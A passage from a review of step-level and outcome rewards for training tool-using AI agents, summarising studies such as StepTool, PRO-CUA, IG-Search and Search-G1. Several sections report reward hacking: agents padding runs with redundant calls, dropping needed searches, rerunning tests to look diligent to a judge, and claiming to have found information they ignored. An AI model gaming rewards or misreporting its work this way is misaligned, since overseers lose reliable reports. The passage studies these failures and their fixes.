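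Developers rarely release the exact model they started reinforcement learning from, so Oh and colleagues mostly had to use a substitute. To measure the effect of the substitution, they trained a small model themselves on two puzzle games and used progress advantage to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, they chose a successful attempt every time with the true starting model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points with a substitute.

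In the other game, FrozenLake, a move goes as intended only 80% of the time. The true starting model did little better than the substitute, and both fell well short of a perfect choice. An advantage measures the quality of decisions, so it can't be used to identify the attempts in which good decisions had bad results by chance.

### Comparing candidates before acting

Choosing among finished runs doesn't help if the first run has already cancelled the wrong order. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, found that mistakes were often hard to undo. Of the failed runs they examined, 95% still couldn't be recovered by going back one step, and 76% couldn't be recovered by going back four. The agent's preference was also a poor guide, since at 49% of the points where runs had branched, the tool it preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative.

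The agent proposes three actions at each step. A scorer estimates the value of each action and its own confidence in that estimate, and the agent executes the action with the highest product of the two. The method keeps only one run going, so in principle an agent could use it on a live system.

To learn such comparisons, the scorer needs examples of different actions in the same situation, but a log records only the action the agent took. Li and colleagues obtained pairs from three sources:

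- logged runs that reached similar situations and then continued differently;
- a simulator that assigns success probabilities to sequences of tools;
- a language model that imagines how each of two actions would play out.

The training loss penalises errors in the *difference* between the two values as well as in the values themselves.

On Toolathlon, whose tasks take about 13.5 tool calls, a Qwen2.5-7B agent trained and guided by the scorer succeeded 47.8% of the time, against 32.7% for the best competing method. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the success rate averaged 49.7%. AgentPRM was among the weaker methods here, with success rates between 12.0% and 28.3%. A competitor's reimplementation of a method may perform worse than the original, but the contrast with AgentPRM's own WebShop results shows how much a scorer's usefulness can depend on the agent and the task.

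Selection accounts for only part of the gain, because the scorer also supplied 60% of the reward used to train the agent. When the agent proposed one action per step instead of three, average success fell to 42.8%. This suggests that choosing among three actions added about seven percentage points, although the change also affected the training runs. In all these tests, GPT-4o judged success from the record of the run, which is a weaker check than inspecting the final state.

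The scorer's estimates were less accurate on long tasks. The correlation between predicted and observed differences in value was 0.90 on a benchmark that averages 3.2 calls per task, but only 0.31 on Toolathlon. A scorer can evidently improve an agent's choices without estimating their value well.

The simulator contributed the most of the three sources, since average success fell to 38.6% without it. Instead of running real tools, it gives each tool a random success rate, drawn around the overall success rate in the logs. It also gives each move from one tool to another a reliability, drawn around how often agents made that move. The value of a sequence is the product of these numbers, so common sequences tend to get higher values, whether or not they suit the user's request. Some of the scorer's usefulness may therefore come from information about what agents usually do next.

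### Scoring steps in data analysis

Data analysis is a useful further test because an agent's code can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that claimed to have drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads. Its code ran and saved a map, but the zone was missing from it. A general-purpose step scorer marked the step as correct.

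Such scorers also penalised useful exploration. For example, an agent may guess a column name, get an error, look at the file and then use the right name. The scorers often gave the guess a very low score even when the run ended with a correct answer. On a sample of questions from DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, using three such scorers to choose among runs did no better than majority voting.

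Qiu and colleagues built a scorer called DataPRM that can run its own code to check a step. It gives 1 to a sound step, 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can correct from the resulting error, and 0 to a mistake that leads to a dead end. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the training labels. In a spot check of 100 labels, 86 matched human judgment.

With 16 runs to choose from, DataPRM selected a correct answer for 184 of DABStep's 450 questions. Majority voting got 171, and having the agent's own 235-billion-parameter model grade the runs got 179. On 78 scientific tasks, DataPRM solved 20, majority voting 18 and the agent's own model 19. The advantage over majority voting on DABStep is fairly clear, but the margins over the agent's own model could be due to chance. However, DataPRM is much smaller than that model, with 4 billion parameters.

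When a 72-billion-parameter scorer for mathematics chose from 16 runs instead of eight, the number of correct answers fell from 141 to 131. As with the outcome-only scorer on WebShop, the extra runs gave it more chances to choose badly.

Qiu and colleagues call interaction with the environment critical, and the evidence for this is strongest when there are few runs to choose from. With four runs, a scorer that only reasoned in text got 152 questions right, and letting it run code over several rounds raised that to 165. With 16 runs, the same change raised the total only from 175 to 179. Adding the half-point for correctable mistakes led to two more correct answers with four runs and five more with 16.

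## Training agents with rewards for each tool call

When developers use step scores as training rewards, the agent can learn to propose better actions. But if the rewards are flawed, it can learn bad habits, such as avoiding useful calls or repeating pointless ones.

### Scoring a call for success and contribution

StepTool gives each step its own reward. Yu and colleagues score an intermediate step on whether the tool call succeeded (0 or 1) and on how much it contributed to the final answer (0 to 5). They score the last step only on whether the answer solves the user's query. For a run of T steps:

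reward for step t = α × call success + contribution, if t is before T

reward for step T = whether the query is solved

The weight α sets how much a successful call counts. The method also rescales the intermediate and final rewards so that they are comparable.

A program first checks the tool name and parameters. If they are valid, GPT-4 judges from the tool's response whether the call worked. For example, a well-formed search may return a request for an author's name, which counts as a failed call. GPT-4 also rates each step's contribution and marks the final answer as "Solved", "Unsure" or "Unsolved".

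The training procedure is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict how much reward is still to come. The procedure estimates the advantage of a step as the reward that actually follows, discounted by γ per step, minus that prediction:

advantage = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(T−t) r_T − V(s_t)

A step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the scores of later steps. The main experiments started from ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to use tools by imitation. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on ToolLens and on three task sets from StableToolBench, which simulates web services' responses.

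| Training | I1 | I2 | I3 | ToolLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50.6 | 47.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| PPO, final reward only | 50.9 | 46.6 | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| StepTool | 61.1 | 56.6 | 45.9 | 47.3 |

StepTool also beat imitation by 5 to 11 points when the agent could back up and try other calls. With two other base models, the gains ranged from 1 to 12 points.

StepTool differs from the final-reward version in both its rewards and how it assigns credit across steps, so Yu and colleagues tested each separately. Performance fell when they set all the intermediate rewards to zero, and also when they kept those rewards but trained with ordinary PPO on partial runs.

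GPT-4 judged success in the tests too, so the agent might have learned to write answers that GPT-4 tends to accept. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the final-reward version was trained on the same GPT-4 judgments and barely improved on imitation.

### When five mediocre steps beat two good ones

Adding up contribution scores can favour long runs. Two steps that each score a perfect 5 total 10, but five steps that each score only 3 total 15. Five equal steps have a higher total than two perfect ones whenever each scores above 2.

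The final reward and the discount change this comparison. Suppose contributions run from 0 to 1, a solved query earns 1, and both runs solve it. One run takes two good steps worth 0.8 each, and the other takes five mediocre steps worth 0.4 each. With γ = 0.9, the short run earns 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.33. The totals for three discounts are:

| Discount γ | Two good steps | Five mediocre steps |
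|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | 2.46 | 2.58 |
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 2.23 |

Discounting reduces the longer run's return more because its final reward comes later. In this example, the shorter run has the higher return if γ is below about 0.92. But if every successful call also earns 0.2, the longer run again has the higher return at γ = 0.9, with 3.05 compared to 2.71.

Discounting also doesn't stop an agent from adding steps to a good run. Suppose the agent already has everything it needs. Answering now earns 1, while making one more call with a score of c and then answering earns c + γ. The extra call increases the total reward whenever c is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, even a call that GPT-4 rates 1 out of 5 increases the total to 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Subtracting the predicted value doesn't help, since the prediction is the same for both options.

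StepTool gives redundant steps lower scores, but never negative ones, and a redundant call that succeeds still earns a reward of α. This gives the agent an incentive to make unnecessary calls. Potential-based shaping avoids this incentive because its progress rewards cancel out over the run. A large enough penalty per call would also remove it.

It's unclear whether StepTool's agents made unnecessary calls. The main measures are the share of tasks solved and the share of relevant tools used, and neither falls when an agent makes extra calls. The tasks typically need no more than six calls.

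### Judging an action without a reference answer

Another way to reward a step is to compare it with the action taken at the same point in a successful run. For an agent that operates websites, a program can check that the agent chose the same type of action, typed similar text and clicked inside the right box. This check takes little compute, but it can fail to reward actions that work equally well. If the customer's order page has both a "Cancel" button and a menu option that does the same thing, an agent that picks the one the successful run didn't use gets almost no reward. The method also can't use failed runs as a source of reference actions.

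*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang et al., 2026) uses a grading model instead. Its agents work from screenshots of live websites. In each of ten rounds, the current agent attempts 256 tasks, and the system saves the situations the agent reaches. The agent then proposes several actions for each saved situation, without executing them, and the grading model approves or rejects each action. GRPO makes the approved actions more likely.

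The grader sees the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the target of the proposed action marked on it. Its instructions are to reject an action for any of these faults:

- It targets the wrong element or one that doesn't exist.
- It assumes something that the screen doesn't show.
- It needlessly repeats an earlier step or scrolls to no purpose.
- It works but brings the agent no closer to the goal.

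The grader must also predict what the action would do, and reject it if some alternative would clearly be better.

Each action is compared only with other actions proposed in the same situation, and no reward carries over from later steps, so an agent can't increase its reward by making the run longer. However, a step whose benefit comes much later gets credit only if the grader foresees it.

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, using the same situations from successful runs. The untrained 4-billion-parameter agent completed 27.5% of the tasks. Training with reference actions raised this to 34.7%, and training with a grader raised it to 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the grader. The full method, which can also learn from failed runs, reached 42.4%. About two points of its 7.7-point advantage over reference matching came from the change of reward,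 and the rest came with the additional situations.

The full method also did better than reference matching on a second benchmark (34.7% versus 27.8%), but slightly worse on a third (28.8% versus 29.9%). With an 8-billion-parameter agent, it did better on all three.

The full method discards runs where the agent never answered, partly because agents often get stuck on one page and produce many near-identical situations. Discarding these runs saves computation but also removes many situations where the agent should have stopped.

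### Why training may tolerate grading errors

In best-of-N selection, a single wrong preference can determine which action the agent executes. In training, each grade has only a small effect, and the updates combine grades from many situations and actions, so He et al. argue that random errors should largely average out.

Suppose a strict grader approves 60% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, while a lenient grader approves 90% and 50%. If either grader chooses between a good and a bad action, with ties broken at random, it will choose the bad one 30% of the time. But if each approval earns the agent a training reward of 1, good actions earn 0.4 more than bad ones on average under both graders. Repeated updates can make the agent choose the good action more reliably than either grader could.

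In the WebVoyager comparison, GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, yet the agents trained with these two graders performed almost equally well. This suggests that a grader's overall strictness matters little, but the comparison didn't test best-of-N with the same graders.

The argument also doesn't cover systematic errors. If a grader usually approves a certain kind of pointless call, averaging more of its grades will reinforce those calls. Even random noise can be harmful, since training with step rewards eventually collapsed in CM2, a checklist method.

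### Avoiding calls to escape penalties

In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered a systematic distortion when they rewarded searches. They had DeepSeek-R1 label every call in a set of search runs for necessity (whether the call makes real progress) and quality (whether the agent used the tool correctly with sensible parameters). Each label is 0 or 1, and the call's score is the product of the two, so an unnecessary call gets 0 however well the agent made it. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labelled runs to predict these scores. The model reads the result of each call before scoring it.

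When the researchers applied GRPO to these scores in the usual way, comparing all the calls in a group of runs with one another, the agent learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones. For example, suppose the first searches in two runs score 0.9 each, and the harder second searches score 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.65, so training discourages both second searches. An agent can avoid that penalty by not searching a second time, even if the question requires it.

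The solution was to compare first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. In the example, second searches average 0.4, so training encourages the better one and discourages the worse one. Training no longer penalizes making a second call on average.

With this correction, adding call scores to the outcome reward under GRPO improved average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks by 1.2 points for agents with 3 billion parameters and 1.7 points for agents with 7 billion. Under PPO, where the reward for a call goes to the end of that call, the gains were 2.2 and 2.0 points. Accuracy improved in 26 of the 28 individual results. Ma, Yang and colleagues weighted the call scores at 0.05 under PPO and 0.01 under GRPO, compared with 1 for the final answer.

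They also used the scores to choose among finished runs, multiplying each run's scores instead of adding them. This has the opposite bias to StepTool's sum, because a longer run looks worse even if every call was useful. Two calls with a score of 0.9 give 0.81, while five such calls give 0.59.

### Making every call to collect the reward

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the opposite distortion. Their agent answers chemistry questions with tools such as database lookups and molecular-weight calculators. Each question has a reference list of tool calls, with 3.15 calls on average. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments.

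After 100 rounds of training, this agent made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. Its recall for the choice of tools was 98.25%, but 97% of its runs used up the allowed calls without giving an answer. The agent had no incentive to finish because an extra call could raise recall but never lower it, while answering earned no reward.

Adding a precision term, which measures the share of the agent's calls that were on the list, solved the problem. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

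F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question needs three calls and the agent makes exactly those, F1 is 1. If it makes 18 calls including the right three, recall is still 1 but precision is 3/18, so F1 is 0.29. Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards of this kind. The three agents trained with these rewards made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished. The tests used one base model with no imitation training beforehand, so the effect of the reward was easy to see.

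A good score for calls doesn't guarantee a good answer. In a separate test, the researchers trained a Llama model first by imitation and then with an F1 reward for calls. The reward training raised its F1 for tool choice from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the share of correct final answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. For two Qwen models, that share rose by 2.5 and 3 points. The reward didn't depend on the final answer, so the agent could choose better tools while getting worse at reporting the results.

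### Repeating tests to look diligent

An agent can also learn to satisfy a grader's idea of careful work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to fix software and carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. The agent first writes a plan, and a language model turns it into stages, each with formal conditions for completion. Programs check some of these conditions, and a judge model checks the rest.

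One condition may require the agent to repeatedly try to fix and retest the software. An agent can mislead the judge by rerunning the same test several times without changing anything. This looks like persistent work in the record, but the reruns provide no new information.

The method therefore adds a separate check of each tool call that can only take reward away. Six rules cover:

- running the same command for a third time in a row;
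- commands that do nothing or only wait;
- commands that print fixed text;
- scripts that print fixed text;
- steps before the end of the run with no tool call;
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between.

In the late run on order 4471, a rule like the last one would penalise the lookup at step 6 but not the identical one at step 4, which follows the cancellation. It would be wrong when the result can change by itself, as with a delivery status or an unreliable test.

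Each step's combined reward starts at +1 if the run succeeds and −1 if it fails. Completing a stage adds 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one, and failing to complete it subtracts the same amount. A step therefore earns 1.5 or 0.5 in a successful run and −0.8 or −1.2 in a failed one, so completing every stage can't make a failed run score better than a successful one. Breaking one of the six rules caps that step's reward at −1.

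Wang, Friedland and colleagues use the stage and call rewards only when all the attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed, which is when outcomes provide the least reliable training signal. Otherwise, they use the outcome alone.

After 30 rounds of training on software tasks, the full method solved 56.0% of 500 test tasks, while the version without penalties for calls solved 49.4%. That version made 18.7% more tool calls, and its repeated commands rose by 66.8% over the untrained model. The full version almost never repeated commands in this way. This is good evidence that the penalties fixed a flaw in the stage rewards, but it doesn't show how either version compares with rewarding the outcome alone.

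### The case for rewarding only the completed task

Each of these distortions came from a reward for intermediate work. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no such rewards. Its customer-service agent talks to a simulated user during training and receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise.

They argue that an agent then can't earn reward just for using the right format or making calls that succeed. It can also try unusual routes without losing reward for departing from a reference, which should encourage exploration. In the two-step and five-step example, both runs would earn 1, so with no discount the agent would have no reason to make the run longer. Jia and colleagues' theorem also supports the position, since it shows that learning from outcomes need not be much harder statistically than learning from step rewards.

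This simple reward can work well. On the retail tasks in τ²-bench, a 32-billion-parameter agent scored 58.2% after imitation training and 67.3% after reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 31.1% to 45.4% on the airline tasks, and from 19.3% to 28.3% on the telecom tasks, which were not part of its training.

The agents also made fewer calls to three general tools, for calculating, thinking and transferring the user to a human, although no reward penalised those calls. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to rely less on tools that contributed little. That seems plausible for calculating and thinking, but fewer transfers are an improvement only if the agent can handle the requests it no longer transfers.

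Rewarding only the completed task still requires a good definition of completion. The training tasks originally required the agent to tell the user certain facts as well, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues removed that requirement because they found it made correct tool use harder to learn. Under their reward, an agent that cancelled order 4471 but never told the customer whether it had shipped would receive the full reward.

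### What each side's experiments control for

Zhao and colleagues compare their agent with versions that skip either imitation training or reinforcement learning, but not with a version that gets rewards for individual tool calls. Their experiments show that outcome rewards can be enough for large gains, without showing that rewarding each call would have done worse.

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on airline tasks from the first version of τ-bench and tested it on the second. Under their initial step rewards, a call that matched a reference action earned 1, a partial match earned at least 0.5, a lookup earned 0.3 and any other change to the database earned 0.1. Errors and duplicate calls carried small penalties.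 The agent trained with these rewards succeeded in 54.0% of the tests, compared with 58.0% before training and 68.0% after training on outcomes alone.

The researchers then checked which kinds of call were more common in successful runs. Lookups were almost equally common in successes and failures, so the researchers reduced the reward for a lookup to zero. Changes that weren't in the reference list were slightly more common in failures, so the researchers added a penalty for them. The agent reached 69.5% with the new values and a different way of combining them with the outcome.

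If every attempt at order 4471 begins with the same shipment lookup, the lookup will be equally common in successes and failures, even if no agent could succeed without it. Comparing how often a call appears in each group can identify a reward that fails to separate good runs from bad ones, but it can't measure what the call contributes.

The 14-point loss is also weak evidence against step rewards. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of it to a lower learning rate, which leaves roughly four points for the rewards. Another agent, trained on outcomes alone with plain GRPO for 480 rounds, also scored 54.0%. The successful outcome-only agent had trained for 60 rounds with a different version of the procedure. The training set-up can therefore matter as much as the choice between step and outcome rewards.

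The table sets out one central comparison from each of six studies. Results are percentages of tasks or questions.

| Study | Comparison | Result | What else to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Step rewards against final reward only, on I1 | 61.1 against 50.9 | The method of assigning credit also differs |
| He and colleagues | Grader against reference actions | 36.6 against 34.7 | Both sides reward individual steps |
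| Ma, Yang and colleagues | Call scores plus outcome against outcome only, 7B agent with GRPO | 48.6 against 46.9 | Same search tool and base model |
| Wang, Friedland and colleagues | With against without penalties for calls | 56.0 against 49.4 | Both sides use stage rewards |
| Modecrua and colleagues | First set of step rewards against outcome only | 54.0 against 68.0 | Learning rate and training length also differ |
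| Zhao and colleagues | Outcome-only training against imitation, on retail tasks | 67.3 against 58.2 | No version has rewards for calls |

The comparison by Ma, Yang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of adding call rewards to an outcome reward, and it shows a modest but fairly consistent gain. StepTool's much larger gain is harder to interpret, although its test with the intermediate rewards set to zero suggests that they helped. Modecrua and colleagues' revised rewards finished only 1.5 points ahead of outcome rewards alone, a difference of three out of 200 test conversations, which could easily be due to chance.

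## Training agents to seek the information they need

Almost any search returns some documents, so checking that the call worked reveals little about whether the agent searched for the right thing. To reward good searches, developers need to measure how much the returned documents help answer the question.

### New documents and repeated ones

StepSearch, a training method from 2025, compares what a search returns with reference documents that together contain the answer. For each reference document, it records the closest match the agent has found so far, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on shared words. It then scores each search:

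reward for a search = average improvement in the closest matches − share of results the agent had already retrieved

Suppose a question needs two documents. The first search finds a close match for one (0.8) and a poor match for the other (0.1), so it scores 0.45. A second search improves the poor match to 0.7, an average improvement of 0.30. But if one of its three results is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33 and the search scores −0.03, even though it found the missing evidence. Repeating the first search would score −1.

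This method takes a lot of preparation. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method needs the reference documents and search keywords for each sub-question, with GPT-4o writing the keywords.

### Confidence in the correct answer

A method called IGPO needs only the question and its correct answer. After each turn, the training program computes the probability that the agent's own model would give the correct answer, given the history so far. The turn's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability since the previous turn.

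Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, found that successful runs in IGPO training accumulated much larger gains than failed ones. They used the gain to decide which unfinished runs to continue during training, rather than as a reward. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related reward, with an average total gain of 4.06 in correct runs and 2.10 in wrong ones, but notes that the correct runs may have had easier questions.

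Liang and colleagues object that a turn contains reasoning, a query and the returned documents, and any of these can raise the model's confidence. Their own method, IG-Search, isolates the documents by swapping them for random ones:

gain = log P(correct answer | history, query, real documents) − average of log P(correct answer | history, query, random documents)

The random documents come from searches on other questions, and the program makes three swaps per search. It also swaps the short summary the agent writes after reading the results. The logarithms are natural and averaged over the answer's tokens, so a gain of 1 means the real documents make each token about 2.7 times as likely on average.

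Removing the documents altogether would be simpler but would shorten the history, which affects the model's probabilities for reasons unrelated to the search. When Liang and colleagues removed them, the trained agent did no better than one trained without an information reward.

### A question with two steps

One of their examples is the question "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" The correct answer is Maximilian Wundt. The agent searches twice, and the table shows the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after each search.

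| Query | With real documents | With random documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "father of modern experimental psychology" | −2.07 | −3.59 | 1.52 |
| "Wilhelm Wundt father" | −0.41 | −1.15 | 0.74 |

The opening search identifies Wilhelm Wundt as the psychologist and happens to return his parents' names. It raises the typical probability of each token from about 3% to 13%. For the follow-up, the program keeps the opening search's results in the history and swaps only the new documents. The new documents raise the probability from 32% to 66%.

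These numbers also illustrate the objection to IGPO. The log-probability rises from −2.07 to −0.41 between one search and the next, and IGPO's rule would reward the whole increase of 1.66. But with random documents it would still have risen to −1.15, so more than half of the increase (0.92) came from the agent's own reasoning and query, such as the thought that it now needed Wilhelm Wundt's father.

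The example also shows a weakness of IG-Search. The opening search had already returned the name Maximilian Wundt, so the agent might have answered correctly without the follow-up. The follow-up has value of information only if it could change the answer, but IG-Search rewards it for making the model more confident.

### Corrections to the raw gain

The program corrects the gain in several ways and multiplies it by 0.3. It then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only for the query's tokens.

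It sets any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. This dead zone is meant for questions the model can already answer. When the agent looked up the year in which the Eiffel Tower was completed, the documents also mentioned 1887, when construction began, which made the model slightly less sure of the correct answer, 1889. The gain was −0.24, so without the dead zone, training would have discouraged a sensible query. A search for the capital of France would have received a reward of 0.13 for confirming what the model already knew. The dead zone covered 36% of searches early in training and 28% at the end.

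The program also shrinks negative gains to a tenth of their size. About 27% of searches had a gain below −0.5 throughout training. At full strength, these penalties taught the agent to search less, and its searches fell steadily towards one per question, compared with about 1.85 under the weaker penalties. Agents had also learned to avoid calls when developers compared easy first searches with harder later ones. Removing the penalties completely also gave worse results than keeping them at a tenth.

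Dividing the bonus by the query's length keeps the agent from padding its queries. A gain of 1.52 is worth 0.456 after weighting. If every token received that amount, the total bonus would be 2.28 for a five-token query and 9.12 for a 20-token query. Without the division, the agent learned to write abnormally long queries.

Finally, the program compresses gains above 3 so a few extreme values don't dominate an update. For example, a gain of 6 becomes about 4.4.

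The table shows how a 3-billion-parameter agent scored when Liang and colleagues removed each correction. The score is exact match averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks. Exact match is the share of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring case, punctuation and articles.

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| No compression of large gains | 0.420 |
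| No dead zone | 0.416 |
| No division by query length | 0.408 |
| No information reward | 0.403 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 0.391 |

With full penalties, training with the information reward gave worse results than training without it. Scores for the full method varied by about half a point between training runs, so the smallest difference in the table is the least certain.

### How large the improvement is

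IG-Search's average score of 0.430 is 0.9 points above GiGPO, the best competing method that credits individual steps, and 1.6 points above the best method that credits whole runs. The lead over GiGPO is small largely because of Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions, on which GiGPO scored 0.641 and IG-Search 0.424. IG-Search beat GiGPO on each of the other six benchmarks, by 4.7 points on average. The overall average gives Bamboogle as much weight as a benchmark with more than 14,000 questions.

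The cleanest comparison for IG-Search is AutoRefine, which is essentially the same method without the information reward. Over three training runs each, IG-Search averaged 0.430 and AutoRefine 0.405. The gain was similar for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at 2.1 to 3.5 points. The extra computation made training about 6% slower.

The agent also became more selective about searching. On questions that need one fact, it searched 1.3 times on average, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine. On questions that need several, it searched about as often as AutoRefine, 2.4 times compared with 2.3.

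There is less evidence on whether IG-Search's random documents improve on IGPO's turn-by-turn comparison. IG-Search scored 2.9 points higher on a measure of word overlap, but the two methods used different search engines and training data.

Liang and colleagues stress that their reward still works when every attempt at a question fails, as happened for about 58% of questions at the start of training. One such question was who directed the film that won Best Picture for 1994. In one attempt, the agent searched for that year's winner and found a page naming *Forrest Gump* and its director, Robert Zemeckis, but then gave the producer's name. In another, it searched for "best picture movies" and found only general history. Plain GRPO gives both attempts an advantage of zero. IG-Search scored the opening searches 1.58 and 0.08, so training encouraged the more precise query.

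### What earns credit, and which step gets it

These methods differ both in what they reward and in how they apply the reward. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, varied the two separately. They built 14,000 training questions with labelled sub-questions and supporting passages, and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model under each condition. They compared three ways to score what a search found:

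- Coverage is the share of sub-questions whose supporting passages the agent has retrieved.
- Coverage with dependencies counts a sub-question only once the agent has also covered the ones it depends on.
- Answer match checks whether any retrieved document contains the final answer.

In one example, the agent has to identify the dynasty of the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. It found the monarch, Naratheinkha, and a passage placing a king called Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but nothing to show that Narathu was the father. Coverage is 2/3, or 1/3 with dependencies, because the dynasty then doesn't count until the agent has established who the father was. Under all three scores, retrieving the same evidence again adds nothing.

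The researchers then either added the score to the reward for the whole attempt or gave it only to the search that found the evidence. In the second case, they compared each search with searches at the same position in other attempts. As a control, they shuffled these credits among the attempts, so a search could receive another's credit. The table shows average F1, which here measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Training on the final answer alone scored 51.25.

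| What earns credit | Credit to whole run | Credit to the query | Shuffled credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 | not tested |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

Crediting the right query matters. Shuffling removed about two thirds of the gain from coverage and made answer match worse than no search reward. The losses were largest on questions that need several facts.

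The effect of dependencies is less certain. Huang and colleagues conclude that when credit goes to individual queries, it is better to credit evidence as soon as the agent finds it. But the two coverage scores ever differed in only 310 of the 7,680 training runs they examined, about 4%. The 1.4-point gap in the final result is surprisingly large for such a rare difference, so some of it may be due to chance. The researchers also used these benchmarks to guide decisions during development, which may inflate the better results.

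Another control tested the idea that search rewards help mainly when all attempts in a group get the same final score. Using coverage credit only in those tied groups gave 52.07, while using it only in the other groups gave 54.02, almost as much as using it everywhere. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from groups whose final scores differ, though it doesn't refute Liang and colleagues' point about failed attempts. One reason may be that attempts with tied scores often retrieve equally useful evidence. In a sample of saved runs, 332 of 768 groups were tied, and coverage with dependencies differed between attempts in only 63 of those.

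Huang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had become better at finding evidence or at using it. On 1,200 separate questions, coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while the agent ran hardly any more searches. At the same level of coverage, its answers were not consistently better than before, so the reward had mainly improved its searching.

### Whether a search was needed

An agent can find the right document and still answer from memory, in which case the search was unnecessary. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search only to the extent that the agent needed it and relied on the results.

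They test whether the model needs to search by asking it the question without access to search. To test whether the answer relies on the retrieved documents, they delete the documents just before the agent answers, leave its reasoning in place, and see whether the answer changes. Running both tests on every attempt would be slow, so they train two small predictors on the model's internal activations. One estimates b, the probability that the model can answer without searching, and the other estimates d, the probability that deleting the documents would change the answer.

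For correct answers, the reward is

with search: 1 + w₁ × d × (1 − b) − a penalty if the agent searched more than once

without search: 1 + w₂ × b

Any correct answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one. Suppose both weights are 0.5. For the capital of France, b might be 0.95 and d 0.2, so a correct answer earns 1.475 if the agent gives it directly and 1.005 if it searches once first. For an obscure question, where b is 0.05 and d is 0.9, a correct answer earns 1.025 if the agent guesses and about 1.43 if it searches first.

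What the model knows and how it uses evidence both change during training, so Cheng and colleagues retrain the predictors every 25 updates. Without retraining, the predictor of need was no better than chance by update 150.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the 3-billion-parameter Search-G1 agent scored 0.453 on exact match with 2.1 searches per question. Search-R1, which rewards mainly the final answer, scored 0.352 with 3.3 searches. Search-G1 also scored higher than every other rival on this benchmark, but its lead over the best of them could be due to chance.

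Cheng and colleagues then replaced a fact in the retrieved documents and checked whether agents that had answered correctly kept their original answer. Search-G1 did so in 3.4% of cases, Search-R1 in 4.9% and IGPO in 5.6%. IGPO, which rewards confidence in the correct answer, was more accurate than Search-R1 but kept its original answer slightly more often, so such a reward can improve accuracy without making the agent rely more on its evidence.

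Removing parts of the reward had the expected effects on another benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without the factor for need, searches rose from 2.8 to 3.1 per question and accuracy fell by about two points. Without the penalty for repeated searches, the number of searches rose to 3.6 and accuracy fell by three points.

Unlike IG-Search, Search-G1 gives no credit for a good search in a run that ends with a wrong answer. The agent in the *Forrest Gump* example would get no credit for its precise first query.

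### Whether the agent depends on what it finds

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term "tool-call hacking" for earning rewards by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers while ignoring what the tools return. In one test, the researchers replaced a tool's entire response with the word "content". An agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers wrote that it had found the information, then moved on.

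One method requires the agent to state after each tool response whether the response was helpful and, if so, to cite the documents it will use. A program checks that the citations exist and match the verdict. It then replaces the cited documents with unrelated text and measures how far the model's probability of answering "helpful" drops. The reward equals the drop, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent called the response unhelpful, the program instead inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent if the probability of answering "helpful" rises.

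This tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the documents, but not whether its final answer does. A judge model checks only whether the cited evidence supports the final answer, so an agent can answer from memory, find a matching document afterwards, and still pass. The inserted passage also need not be true, so the reward could teach an agent to trust anything that sounds relevant.

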